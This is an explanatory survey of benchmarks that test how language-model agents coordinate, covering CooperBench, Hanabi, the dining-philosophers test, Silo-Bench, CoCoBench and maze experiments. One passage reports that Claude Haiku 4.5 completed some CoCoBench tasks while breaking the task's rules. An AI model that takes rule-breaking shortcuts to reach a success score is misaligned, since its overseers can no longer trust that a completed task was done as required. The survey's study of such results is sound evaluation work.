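# Evaluating multi-agent coordination in AI models

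## What coordination is and what a test of it measures

Multi-agent coordination means that two or more agents fit their actions together when the result depends on what all of them do. In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that perceives an environment and acts in it. In most current work, that program is a large language model with tools for editing files, running commands or sending messages. Computer scientists have studied coordination among software agents since the 1980s. It now matters more in practice because coding tools ship teams of agents that share a task list, and because people give errands to agents that then encounter other people's agents. Researchers have responded with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, that measure how well language-model agents coordinate. They disagree about what such a benchmark should look like, partly because they define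 coordination differently.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 652 tasks in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same open-source project. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In one example from the paper, a pair worked on Jinja2, a template engine with a function that groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option, `case_sensitive`, that controls whether "CA" and "ca" go in separate groups and should be off by default. Agent 2 had to add an option, `reverse`, that lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same few lines of code. The agents noticed this, exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, and agreed on who would edit which lines. To avoid a clash, Agent 2 wrote both options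 into its own version and told its partner that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent caught the error, and the task failed.

None of this programming is hard, and Agent 1 had the correct default in its own copy. But the two agents had not agreed on one value. Khatua and colleagues judge that a single message stating it would have prevented the failure.

### Coordination, cooperation and competence

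Coordination means fitting one's actions to those of others when the result depends on both, and the Jinja2 agents failed to do this. *Cooperation as Black Box* (Nandi and Eliott, 2025) quotes Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston's definition of coordination as managing interdependencies between activities. Agents can coordinate whatever their motives. *Scaling Up Agent Coordination Strategies* (Durfee, 2001) gives two examples. A company coordinates with a rival when it times a promotion to undercut the rival's prices, and a driver coordinates with an inattentive driver by passing safely.

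Cooperation is work for a shared or mutual benefit, including when each party could gain by not doing it. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) repeats a similar definition of cooperative AI, as methods that help people and machines improve their joint welfare. By this standard the Jinja2 agents cooperated well enough. Neither stood to gain from the other's failure, and Agent 2 offered to wait until its partner had finished. But they did not coordinate, whereas Durfee's rival companies coordinate without cooperating.

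The research literature often conflates coordination with cooperation. Nandi and Eliott found one tradition that counts agents as cooperative when they share information and another that requires them to have the same payoffs. In some game studies, agents that follow fixed rules "cooperate" whenever their moves happen to match the cooperative outcome. Their main worry is that observers mistake well-timed behaviour for goodwill. The confusion also makes a low test score hard to interpret, because the agents may have been unwilling to help each other, or they may have tried to help and got in each other's way. Test designers need to know which happened because the two problems have different remedies.

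A team can also fail because its members cannot do the work. Evaluations usually control for individual competence with a solo baseline, the score of one agent that does the whole job alone. In CooperBench's solo baseline, one agent writes both features. The coordination gap is the solo baseline minus the team's score.

### Two games

Game theory has simple models of the problem. In a pure coordination game, only matching pays. Suppose that two agents in a mine can each go to an east or a west block of ore, and that a block breaks only if both strike it. With illustrative payoffs, Agent 1's first:

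| | Agent 2 goes east | Agent 2 goes west |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes east** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 goes west** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents have no conflict of interest, so both have reason to cooperate, but the two matching outcomes are equally good, so they can't use the payoffs to choose between them. Agents that choose at random match half the time with two blocks and one time in ten with ten blocks. A message such as "go east" solves the problem. Without one, the agents need a focal point, an option that both tend to choose.

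An assurance game adds a safe alternative. The standard story is the stag hunt: two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone comes home with nothing. Again with illustrative numbers:

| | Agent 2 joins | Agent 2 works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both agents do best if both join, and neither gains by backing out if it is sure the other will join. But if the partner joins with probability p, an agent expects 4p from joining and 3 from working alone, so it should join only if p is above 3/4. A believable promise from the partner might give it enough confidence to join. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each party gains by letting the other down even when it is certain of the other's help. A test built on that dilemma therefore measures willingness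 to cooperate at least as much as ability to coordinate.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) puts both games into ALEM, a survival world in which a team of agents mines, builds, crafts and fights. Some joint tasks give no reward unless enough agents act together. Others give a lone agent some reward and a group more, but a lone attempt fails with a probability of 0.3 on the easy setting and 0.9 on the hard one. If the payoffs were those of the second table, the expected value of working alone would fall from 3 to 2.1 on the easy setting and 0.3 on the hard one. The confidence an agent needs in order to join would then fall from 75% to about 53% and under 8%, respectively. The hard setting therefore probably makes joint action a more obvious choice as well as harder to carry out, so comparing easy and hard scores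 mixes the two effects.

### What each agent can see

In both games the agents see the whole table, which agents at work seldom do. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) distinguishes full observation, where all agents receive the same picture of their environment, from partial observation, where each receives its own incomplete one. In the usual notation, when the world is in state s, agent i receives only an observation oᵢ = Ωᵢ(s), where Ωᵢ is the rule that determines what that agent can see. Each agent chooses an action based on its observation, and the next state depends on s and on all the agents' actions together. Each agent therefore acts with part of the situation hidden and without knowing what the others are about to do.

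*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on Hanabi, a card game built around this difficulty. The players must lay out cards in order, and each sees the partner's hand but not their own. A player can spend one of a limited stock of tokens on a hint about the colour or rank of the partner's cards. A player who holds the right card may have no way of knowing it until the partner gives a hint. Hints provide facts that the receiver needs and cannot get otherwise, so communication matters for a stronger reason than in the mine, where a message only settles a choice between options that both agents can see.

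Experiments on messages have produced seemingly contradictory results. When Tessera and colleagues removed the message channel from ALEM, a team of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents fell from 17.5% to 5.3% of the available coordination reward, while its reward for ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Khatua and colleagues, working with somewhat older models, found that messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly change how many tasks succeeded. The Jinja2 case suggests how both results can hold. A message helps only if it contains the hidden information the partner needs, and those agents discussed line numbers at length without confirming the default. Neither agent could inspect the other's copy, so a false status report went unchallenged. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the actual line of code into the message, which gives the partner something to check.

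### How actions depend on each other in time

Tessera and colleagues also sort joint tasks by Δt = |t − t′|, the number of game steps between one agent's action and the related action of another. When Δt is zero, the agents must act simultaneously, for example by striking the same block on the same step. In a handover, Δt is small. One agent starts to mine a block and another must finish within a window of 9 to 17 steps on ALEM's easy setting, or 3 to 6 on the hard one. In a long-range dependency, Δt is large, as when one agent gathers wood for a pickaxe that a teammate uses much later to mine stone.

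Older test environments each cover mostly one part of this range. Tessera and colleagues place team battles in the video game StarCraft at the simultaneous end, the cooking game Overcooked among the short handovers, and Clean Up, a game about looking after a shared resource, at the long end. To act simultaneously, agents have to pick the same target, position themselves well and agree on when to act, and a message that arrives one step late is useless. In a handover, a short delay is acceptable. With a long-range dependency, exact timing hardly matters, but an agent has to foresee what a teammate will need and keep to the plan. The Jinja2 job had a long-range dependency, since the agents could write their code in any order and the mistake caused problems only after the merge.

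The harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, messages and turns, partly determines which of these dependencies can arise. CooperBench's harness inserts a partner's message into an agent's next prompt and lets both agents work at their own pace. Many other harnesses run agents strictly one after another, so no agent has to act while a partner is acting. La Malfa and colleagues searched the literature on systems of language-model agents from 2022 to 2025 and found only 22 works that explicitly model or discuss agents acting without a common schedule. For comparison, they cite a survey that lists more than 1,400 articles on systems of language-model agents.

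### Who the partner is

In self-play, an agent works with copies of itself, as when two GPT-5 agents share a CooperBench task. In cross-play, it works with different agents that it has not trained with, as when GPT-5 works with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cross-play takes more runs because it matters which model gets which feature. A pool of six features yields 15 pairs, which make 15 self-play tasks but 30 cross-play tasks for two models. Scores may also differ between the two. A copy shares the agent's habits, which may contribute to a good self-play score.

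Ad hoc teamwork is the more general problem of working with unfamiliar teammates without any prior arrangement. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, set it as a challenge to the field and illustrated it with strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist, not knowing who has a phone, who has first-aid training or even who speaks which language. They also proposed a test for comparing two candidate agents:

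1. Draw a task at random, and from a pool of possible teammates draw a team that can do it to a minimum standard.
2. Remove one member at random.
3. Put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second candidate.
4. Repeat with new tasks and teams, and add up the scores. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and that kind of task.

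Since both candidates face the same tasks and the same teammates, a lasting difference in the totals comes from the candidates. The test uses the group's performance to measure an individual. The result also depends on the pool of teammates, so an agent that fits in well with one population may do badly in another.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) counted 464 papers that used the phrase "ad hoc teamwork". Other closely related work uses the name "zero-shot coordination". *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language models, testing whether agents with no shared training and no agreed protocol can adapt to one another in ordinary language.

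### Whether a score means what it seems to

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. Durfee warned that differences in performance may come from the quality of the knowledge that individual agents receive rather than from how well they coordinate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compare one agent that serves every user with a team that has one agent per user. They chose requests that current models can each fulfil, so that differences should reflect coordination rather than skill at the task. Similarly, Khatua and colleagues trained a small model to resolve trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that these would not count as failures of teamwork.

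Durfee's warning is harder to address. The solo agent in CooperBench reads both feature descriptions, while each member of a team reads only its own, so some of the coordination gap comes from dividing the information. For a team of programmers, overcoming this division seems to be exactly what coordination consists of. That view is less convincing where a user could show every agent the whole job.

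Predictive validity, a separate property, is how well a test's scores forecast behaviour outside the test. Agashe and colleagues checked this in a limited way by comparing models' answers to 198 multiple-choice questions about coordination with the same models' play in full games. But the questions came from those games, so even a close match would not show how the models behave in an office or a hospital.

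Researchers measure coordination in four ways. Some test component skills one at a time, such as inferring what a partner intends. Others give the same job to a team and to a single agent and compare the results. A third group treats coordination as a property of the whole system, including the models, the harness and the pattern of communication. A fourth observes agents that serve different people in realistic shared environments, such as a clinic's calendar. These researchers disagree about whether tests between AI agents show how agents would work with humans, whether isolated tests predict behaviour in realistic settings, and how to test strategic planning together with situational awareness. On the first question, Khatua and colleagues hypothesise, but have not shown, that both kinds of teamwork rely on the same abilities. Strategic planning means choosing a sequence of actions based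 on what others are likely to do, and situational awareness means what an agent knows about its task, its partners and its own circumstances.

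## Testing the component skills one at a time

The CooperBench score for the Jinja2 job shows only that the pair failed. Khatua and colleagues had to read the messages to learn that the agents had never agreed on a default value. Researchers who test component skills want to identify the fault from the score alone. They pick one skill that coordination requires, such as predicting a partner's next move or taking turns with a tool, and build a task in which little else can go wrong. Agashe and colleagues took the idea from unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately.

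Tests of a single skill use small, artificial tasks, so a program can generate them together with exact answers, and nobody has to judge whether a transcript shows good teamwork. New instances are easy to generate, so researchers can repeat a test many times, and a model can't have memorised an instance that is newer than its training data. Researchers can also raise the difficulty in one respect, such as by adding agents, while keeping everything else the same.

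Testing a skill in isolation also rules out some explanations for a failure. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, players who all share the same payoff have no reason to let each other down, so a low score can't come from unwillingness to cooperate. It could still come from incompetence at the task, so Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, chose sorting, which is trivial for a computer. Each agent saw one segment of the data, and the group had to agree on a single order. Success dropped sharply as the group grew, and the sorting itself is too simple to explain much of the drop.

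### Understanding a partner

The LLM-Coordination benchmark by Agashe and colleagues uses four pure coordination games. In Hanabi, a card game, players see only their partner's hand. In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it. In Collab Capture, two agents corner an adversary in a maze where buttons in one room open doors in another. In Collab Escape, two agents must repair two generators while an adversary hunts them, and they win if either gets out.

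The component test consists of 198 multiple-choice questions drawn from these games. The researchers picked 66 tricky moments (28 from Hanabi, 25 from Overcooked and 13 from the other two) and wrote three questions about each. One question tests whether the model understands the environment, for example what the layout allows. Another tests whether it can tell what its partner intends or needs. The third tests joint planning by asking for the best next action. In one Overcooked scene, a cook is about to add the third onion, and the model has to work out what the other cook should do next.

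Of the three skills, the models were best at understanding the environment, worse at reasoning about their partner, and worst at joint planning, where some scored below random guessing. Their play followed a similar pattern. In Overcooked, where a player can see most of what matters, GPT-4-turbo outscored agents trained specifically for the game in three of five kitchens. In Hanabi, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it reached only about half the maximum score, even with extra steps that made it consider its partner's view and double-check its own move. The models tested, including GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and Mixtral, are now well out of date.

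It is also unclear how far joint planning is a separate skill. A model that misreads the kitchen or its partner is unlikely to choose the best action. If it understands the environment in 80% of scenes and the partner in 60%, and the errors are independent, it understands both in only 48%. Its planning score could then be low even if its planning were perfect. Since each scene comes with all three questions, one could check this by scoring planning only in scenes where the model got the other two right.

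### Choosing the same option without a message

Agents that must make matching choices without communicating need focal points, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if they match. People often choose 1, 50 or 100 because these stand out.

A shared tendency doesn't have to be strong to help. Suppose two agents with ten options share a favourite, choose it with probability 0.7 and spread the other 0.3 evenly over the remaining nine options. They both choose the favourite with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and they match on one of the others with probability 9 × (0.3/9)² = 0.01. In total they match 50% of the time, compared with 10% if they chose at random. But if their favourites differ, they match only about 6% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

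Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players pick the same option. They multiplied it by the number of options so that random choice scores 1. The pair with the shared favourite would score 5.

More than 20 models answered 28 questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. The instructions came in three versions: simply pick an answer, guess what another participant would pick, or try to match the other participant. The models did better than the people when told simply to pick an answer. Their lead narrowed under the other two instructions, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

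The result under "pick" is weak evidence of coordination, because nobody was trying to match. The models matched because their habits are alike, and models from the same family matched even more often. A better sign of skill is how much the score improves when the instruction changes from picking to matching. The people look better than the models on that measure.

Longer reasoning did not help either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. Prompting the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans helped more. It raised their scores to human level or above, so they evidently had the relevant knowledge but had not used it.

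In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play single-round games with no messages or shared memory. Each copy knew that the other player was running the same model. The researchers scored the results against a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A score of 1 means the best joint outcome, 0 means the worst equilibrium in which the players behave alike, and −1 means the worst joint outcome. Of the 13 models, two commercial ones, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 almost everywhere and often came close to 1. Several small models also did well in games that reward matching choices.

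### Choosing different options

Similarity is a handicap when agents have to make different choices. If two copies reason identically about which of two jobs to take, they take the same one. In the games that reward different choices, several of the small models tested by Sinishaw and colleagues scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome. These included Gemma 3 12B, which had scored well on matching.

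The two commercial models mostly avoided this problem. The researchers attribute the small models' failures to the copies having no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts contained those numbers, a capable model could have used a convention such as "Player 1 takes the first job". The results would then show an ability to use a small difference between the players, which is a different skill from coordinating when there is no difference.

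The advantage of being copies also largely disappeared in games between teams of two or three agents. With three actions to choose from, nearly all the models scored below 0 in most games. But the researchers left out the two commercial models because of cost, so this finding covers only models of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers, a classic problem in computer science, to test whether agents can act differently from one another when they need to. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. At each step an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it holds or wait. If all five grab the fork on their left, nobody can eat and the group is in deadlock.

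Suppose that each agent independently reaches left with probability p and right otherwise. The probability that all five reach the same way and deadlock is p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵, which is about 6% at p = 0.5 and 59% at p = 0.9. A shared preference for one side would help the agents in a matching game, but it makes deadlock more likely here.

In DPBench, agents that chose random legal actions ended in deadlock in 13.3% of runs. All five language models did worse, from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although with 20 to 30 runs per model GPT-5.2's result could be chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

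| Condition | Runs ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Default prompt, no messages, five agents | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages before each action | 0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Rule that gives neighbours different first forks | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at the same time, so they may discover a clash but can't resolve it. Three rounds give them time to revise their plans. Under the fork rule, an agent's seat number determines which fork it takes first, so the agents' choices differ without any discussion.

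The drop with ten agents is harder to explain. In the simple model above, if five agents deadlock 90% of the time, p is about 0.98, and ten agents with the same p would still deadlock 81% of the time. Gemini's actual rate was 10%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that a larger table has many more possible arrangements of forks, but the agents probably also behaved differently in the larger group.

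The researchers conclude that the protocol (the rules for acting and communicating), rather than the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. This goes further than their evidence. The protocol clearly matters a great deal, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had very different deadlock rates under the same protocol, and the researchers tried most of the changes only on Gemini.

The deadlock score also counts runs in which the agents never blocked the table but hadn't all eaten enough after 30 steps. When the agents took turns, which removes the problem of simultaneous choice, Claude Opus 4.5 still "deadlocked" in 60% of runs, mainly because its agents kept waiting. Even with a test this narrow, someone may need to read the logs to see why a run failed.

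### Combining scattered information

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 algorithmic tasks to test whether agents that can exchange messages freely can turn them into an answer. A program divides the data equally among the agents, and each agent has to submit the complete answer. The agents have no assigned roles and decide what to send and to whom.

The tasks come in three levels, according to how much communication they need. To find the largest number, each agent can report its own maximum to one collector. To compute running totals, each agent mainly needs a figure from its neighbour. To sort all the data, any agent may need information from any other. The researchers tested teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, using three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files) and three open-weight models. They ran 30 tasks in each of the 54 configurations,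 for a total of 1,620 experiments.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%. In the solo baseline, where one agent received all the data, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell from 96.7% at the easiest level to 80.0% at the hardest. The rate for a pair working on the same amount of data fell much further, from 82.0% to 41.0%. With 50 agents, the team's success rate at the hardest level was zero.

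The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When 20 DeepSeek agents looked for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their messages to one agent, which is close to the best arrangement. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate well but fail to combine what they have gathered. Part of the evidence is that DeepSeek averaged 88.0% for partly correct answers at the easiest level but only 62.0% for exact ones. However, the partial score at that level counts agents whose answer is close to the right one, which doesn't show that they had all the data.

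The logs are better evidence, and they support this conclusion less strongly. The researchers classified the faults in about 300 runs, some of which had more than one. The most common fault, in 37.2% of runs, was that an agent submitted its answer too early. For example, one agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 others when it answered 208 instead of 114. In 29.9% of runs, the agents submitted conflicting answers. In 28.6%, the agents had received all the data, according to the logs, and still got the answer wrong, as when one group submitted 619 instead of 620. Agents therefore did sometimes fail to combine information, but at least as often they failed to notice that they didn't yet have enough of it.

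### Whether the skills are separate

A test of component skills is most useful if the components really differ. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, examined this with 897 household tasks for two to four simulated robots. Each task targets one of four skills. The table gives success rates for three of the 11 models they tested:

| Skill | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
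|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Put several objects in different places | 57.3% | 38.1% | 95.0% |
| Ordering | Fill a cabinet, then close it | 90.2% | 94.7% | 4.9% |
| Mutual exclusion | Slice several foods with one knife | 96.5% | 93.9% | 1.3% |
| Handover | Pass objects across a shared table | 94.2% | 85.7% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall success rate, 84.8%, against 24.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model. But the smaller model was far better at allocation, which can't be seen from the overall rates alone.

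Besides measuring success, Chen and colleagues score how well the robots used the target skill in each run. The allocation score is the time a good reference plan takes divided by the time the team took, capped at 1. The ordering score is based on the share of relevant actions that came in a permitted order. The handover score falls when objects pile up on the shared table or a robot waits for an object that hasn't arrived. The mutual exclusion score is the share of attempts to take the tool that caused no clash, multiplied by a factor for speed. If robots reach for the knife ten times and clash twice, and the run takes 25% more steps than the reference plan, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

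These scores show shortcuts that can't be seen from success rates alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 63.1% of tasks but kept to the rules in only 47.2%, so it must have broken the rules in some of the tasks it completed. Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem, since it kept to the rules in 96.3% of runs but succeeded in 78.5%.

To show that the four skills are separate, Chen and colleagues applied all four scoring formulas to GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and found almost no correlation between the scores (−0.10 to 0.16). But this is only one model, and it scored 0.96 or more on three of the skills, which leaves little variation to correlate. Across the 11 models, average scores for mutual exclusion and handover have a correlation of about 0.8. Allocation is separate, since models that score well on it tend, if anything, to score worse on handover. The benchmark therefore probably measures at least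 two abilities, but perhaps not four.

The main experiment has a more basic problem with construct validity, because a single model received all the robots' observations and chose every robot's actions. This tests whether a model can plan for a team, but not whether it can act without knowing what a partner sees or will do. Chen and colleagues compared this arrangement with separate agents on a smaller set of 240 tasks, using four models. Success averaged 48.0% with one planner, 39.6% with separate agents that could broadcast messages and 36.7% with those that could not. Removing the robots' camera images made little difference, so poor vision doesn't explain the failures.

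### Whether agents use the skills together

The main objection to isolated tests is that an agent can have every skill a job needs and still fail to combine them. Suppose a job needs four skills and an agent succeeds at each in 90% of separate tests. Even if each skill is just as reliable in combination, these scores don't determine how often the agent will succeed at the whole job. All four skills succeed together 90% of the time if their failures always coincide, 66% if the failures are independent, and 60% if no two ever coincide. The rate could be lower still if the agent uses a skill less reliably when it has to attend to the other three.

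An agent on a real job also has to recognise which skill it needs. Isolated tests usually make this obvious. In Silo-Bench, for example, the prompt describes how the data is divided. A test that specifies who holds which information cannot measure whether an agent would have looked for it unprompted. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that each held private information and could contact the others. Agents with a full directory of their colleagues often contacted nobody. Some dismissed their colleagues as irrelevant to the job, and some wrote their documents around the missing information. Agents that did ask often failed to use the replies, and some repeated a request after learning that the item was unavailable.

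In the DPBench experiment above, a one-paragraph instruction to think about the others cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90% to 5%, which suggests that the model could already reason about its neighbours but did not do so by default. In Collab Escape, Agashe and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo interpret its partner's actions before choosing its own, and its success rate rose from 50% to 83%. This is weak evidence by itself, because with three trials in each of two scenarios the difference is only two escapes, but it is consistent with the DPBench result and with the effect of the cultural prompt on focal points.

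Defenders of isolated tests can reply that the tests are meant to diagnose failures, not to forecast how a team will do. Programmers don't expect unit tests to prove that a whole program works, but a failed test shows them where to look. On this view, the effect of prompts is a reason to run more isolated tests. If a hint restores the score, the agent had the skill but failed to use it, and if no hint helps, it may lack the skill. These problems need different remedies, and a single score for a whole job can't show which one occurred.

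This reply is good but limited. Accepting it means giving up some uses of the scores, such as choosing between two models for a job based on their results in separate tests. It is also one reason some researchers test awareness and planning together.

A diagnosis should also lead to a fix that works. Yang and colleagues found that their sorting agents had trouble keeping track of shared information, following the same conventions and stopping at the right time. When they had the agents exchange basic facts about their data early on and check the result before a single final submission, success on the same task improved substantially across models. A harder test of the diagnosis would be to give this routine to agents working on a full job, such as CooperBench's programming tasks, and see whether they succeed more often.

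## Comparing joint work with solo work

Some researchers start with the whole job instead of its component skills, and compare a team's score on it with the solo baseline. They consider coordination a separate ability, which a model may lack even if it does the job well alone. They use the difference between its solo and team scores to measure how much it lacks.

With S for the solo baseline and T for the team's score, the coordination gap is

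G = S − T.

A gap of 20 percentage points is a larger loss for a model with a lower solo success rate. Khatua and colleagues compare a fall from 50% to 30%, which is a loss of 40% of the solo rate, with a fall from 80% to 60%, which is a loss of 25%. They therefore also report retention, T/S, which is 60% in the first case and 75% in the second. Retention is less reliable for a model that rarely succeeds alone, because a few tasks can change it a great deal.

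### The maze experiment

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Tim Davidson and colleagues used mazes to compare how well AI models perform together and alone. Psychologists had used mazes since the 1980s to study how pairs of people learn to understand each other. Mazes suit this comparison because one agent can also solve them alone. Many tests of teamwork use tasks that only a team can do, so they have no solo baseline.

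Each joint run had five steps:

1. A program generated a maze of 6×6 cells, with walls in about 30% of them and a shortest route that averaged seven to nine moves.
2. It made two copies and hid a random half of the cells in each, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze.
3. Each of two agents received one copy. They could talk for up to 50 turns in any notation they liked.
4. The agents moved one cell at a time, and a move counted only when both had agreed to it.
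5. Another model, GPT-4.1, extracted the agreed route from the conversation. A program then checked the route under many possible coordinate systems, so that an unusual notation would not count against the pair.

The main score gives credit for partial progress. It is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route has eight moves and the agents stop two moves short, they score 0.75. If they end up farther from the goal than they began, the score is negative.

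The researchers compared three conditions, running each of 32 models 100 times per condition. In the first, one agent saw the full map. In the second, one agent received both half-maps and had to combine them. In the third, two copies of the model received one half-map each.

The second condition distinguishes failures caused by split information from failures caused by collaboration. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 0.95 with the full map, 0.85 with both half-maps and 0.55 as a pair, for a total loss of 0.40. Split information accounts for 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 of this, since a single agent also has trouble piecing two half-maps together. Collaboration accounts for the other 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30. Without the second condition, the experimenter would attribute the whole 0.40 to collaboration.

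About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two half-maps, and nearly all did even worse in pairs. Conversation length doesn't seem to explain the drop, since conversations usually took 20 to 40 short messages and pairs that failed had rarely run out of turns.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their joint scores varied widely. GPT-5 pairs averaged 0.99, o3 pairs 0.88 and GPT-4.1 mini pairs 0.39. The GPT-4.1 mini pairs reached the goal in only 1% of runs, but partial credit raised their average. Distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, did especially badly. GPT-5 nano scored 0.38.

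### Agreeing on what words mean

Two agents running Grok 3 show how a pair can fail. Both described cells with pairs of numbers, but the first gave the row before the column and the second did the reverse. Neither explained its system. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) read the same either way, so nothing alerted them to the difference. The first agent proposed a move to (1,2), an open cell on its map. The second replied that (1,2) was a wall, but it meant a different cell. The first agent apologised and accepted that the open cell was a wall.

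Psychologists use the term "grounding" for making sure that both sides understand a message in the same way. Strong models often began grounding immediately. In one run, o3 began by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top-left corner. It listed the contents of every cell on its map and asked for the ones it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini only explained what the symbols meant and described the cells next to the start. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps, instead asking for information one move at a time.

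Davidson and colleagues tested how closely grounding correlates with success by having models annotate 50 conversations from each of 53 pairings. Each agent could earn its pair up to three points, one each for confirming the start and goal, sharing its map, and trying to merge the two maps. The pair earned two more points for merging the maps at the outset, or one for merging them gradually. Dividing the total by eight gives a grounding score between 0 and 1. If both agents confirm the start and goal and share their maps, but only one tries to merge them, and does so gradually, the pair scores (4 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.75.

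Across the 53 pairings, the grounding score correlated at 0.69 with the maze score. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, and other pairs averaged 0.47, but planning ahead helped only when the agents had also done some grounding. This makes sense, since an agent can't plan a route through cells it knows nothing about. These are correlations, though, and stronger models may both do more grounding and solve mazes better for other reasons. The researchers controlled for strength using three broad groups, so models in the same group may still differ in strength.

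### Mixed pairs and the first speaker

When two different models worked together, the result often depended on which one spoke first:

| Stronger and weaker model | Stronger speaks first | Weaker speaks first | Two copies of the stronger | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
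| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The second speaker tends to adopt the first speaker's style. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 agreed and proposed another step to the right, instead of setting out its whole map as it had when it spoke first. But the order doesn't always affect the score, since o3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 whichever of them began.

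A pair of different models usually did no better than two copies of the stronger model, even though the stronger model could veto every bad move. Sometimes the mixed pair did worse than two copies of even the weaker model. For example, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored about 0.3 together, less than each scored when paired with a copy of itself.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite result. It scored 0.48 with its own copy but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Gemini spoke first, higher than either model's self-play score. Part of this gap comes from the grading rather than skill. Claude Sonnet 4 pairs sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, and the grading program counted this as failure even though the rules did not clearly forbid it. The pairs also got stuck asking each other to confirm a move they had already agreed on. A self-play score can therefore understate how well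 a model works with other partners.

The effect of the first speaker led Davidson and colleagues to a remedy they call relay inference. A strong model, o3 in the experiment, starts the conversation with a weak one, and a second copy of the weak model replaces o3 after two, four, six or eight turns. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weak models, although o3 had seen only half the maze and so could not give away the solution. The reverse order, with two weak models starting and o3 taking over, worked less well. The longer the weak models had already talked, the more trouble o3 had rescuing the run, perhaps because it adopted their style.

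### The same comparison in programming

Khatua and colleagues wanted to measure the gap between joint and solo work on tasks that people do, rather than on a toy problem like a maze. CooperBench's 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The researchers started from changes that human contributors had made to these libraries, then wrote further features that might plausibly be under development at the same time. There are 199 features in 34 pools, and each task pairs two features from the same pool. For every pool, the researchers wrote one solution containing all its features and checked that it passed all the tests, to ensure that every task was possible. In 77% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict when merged.

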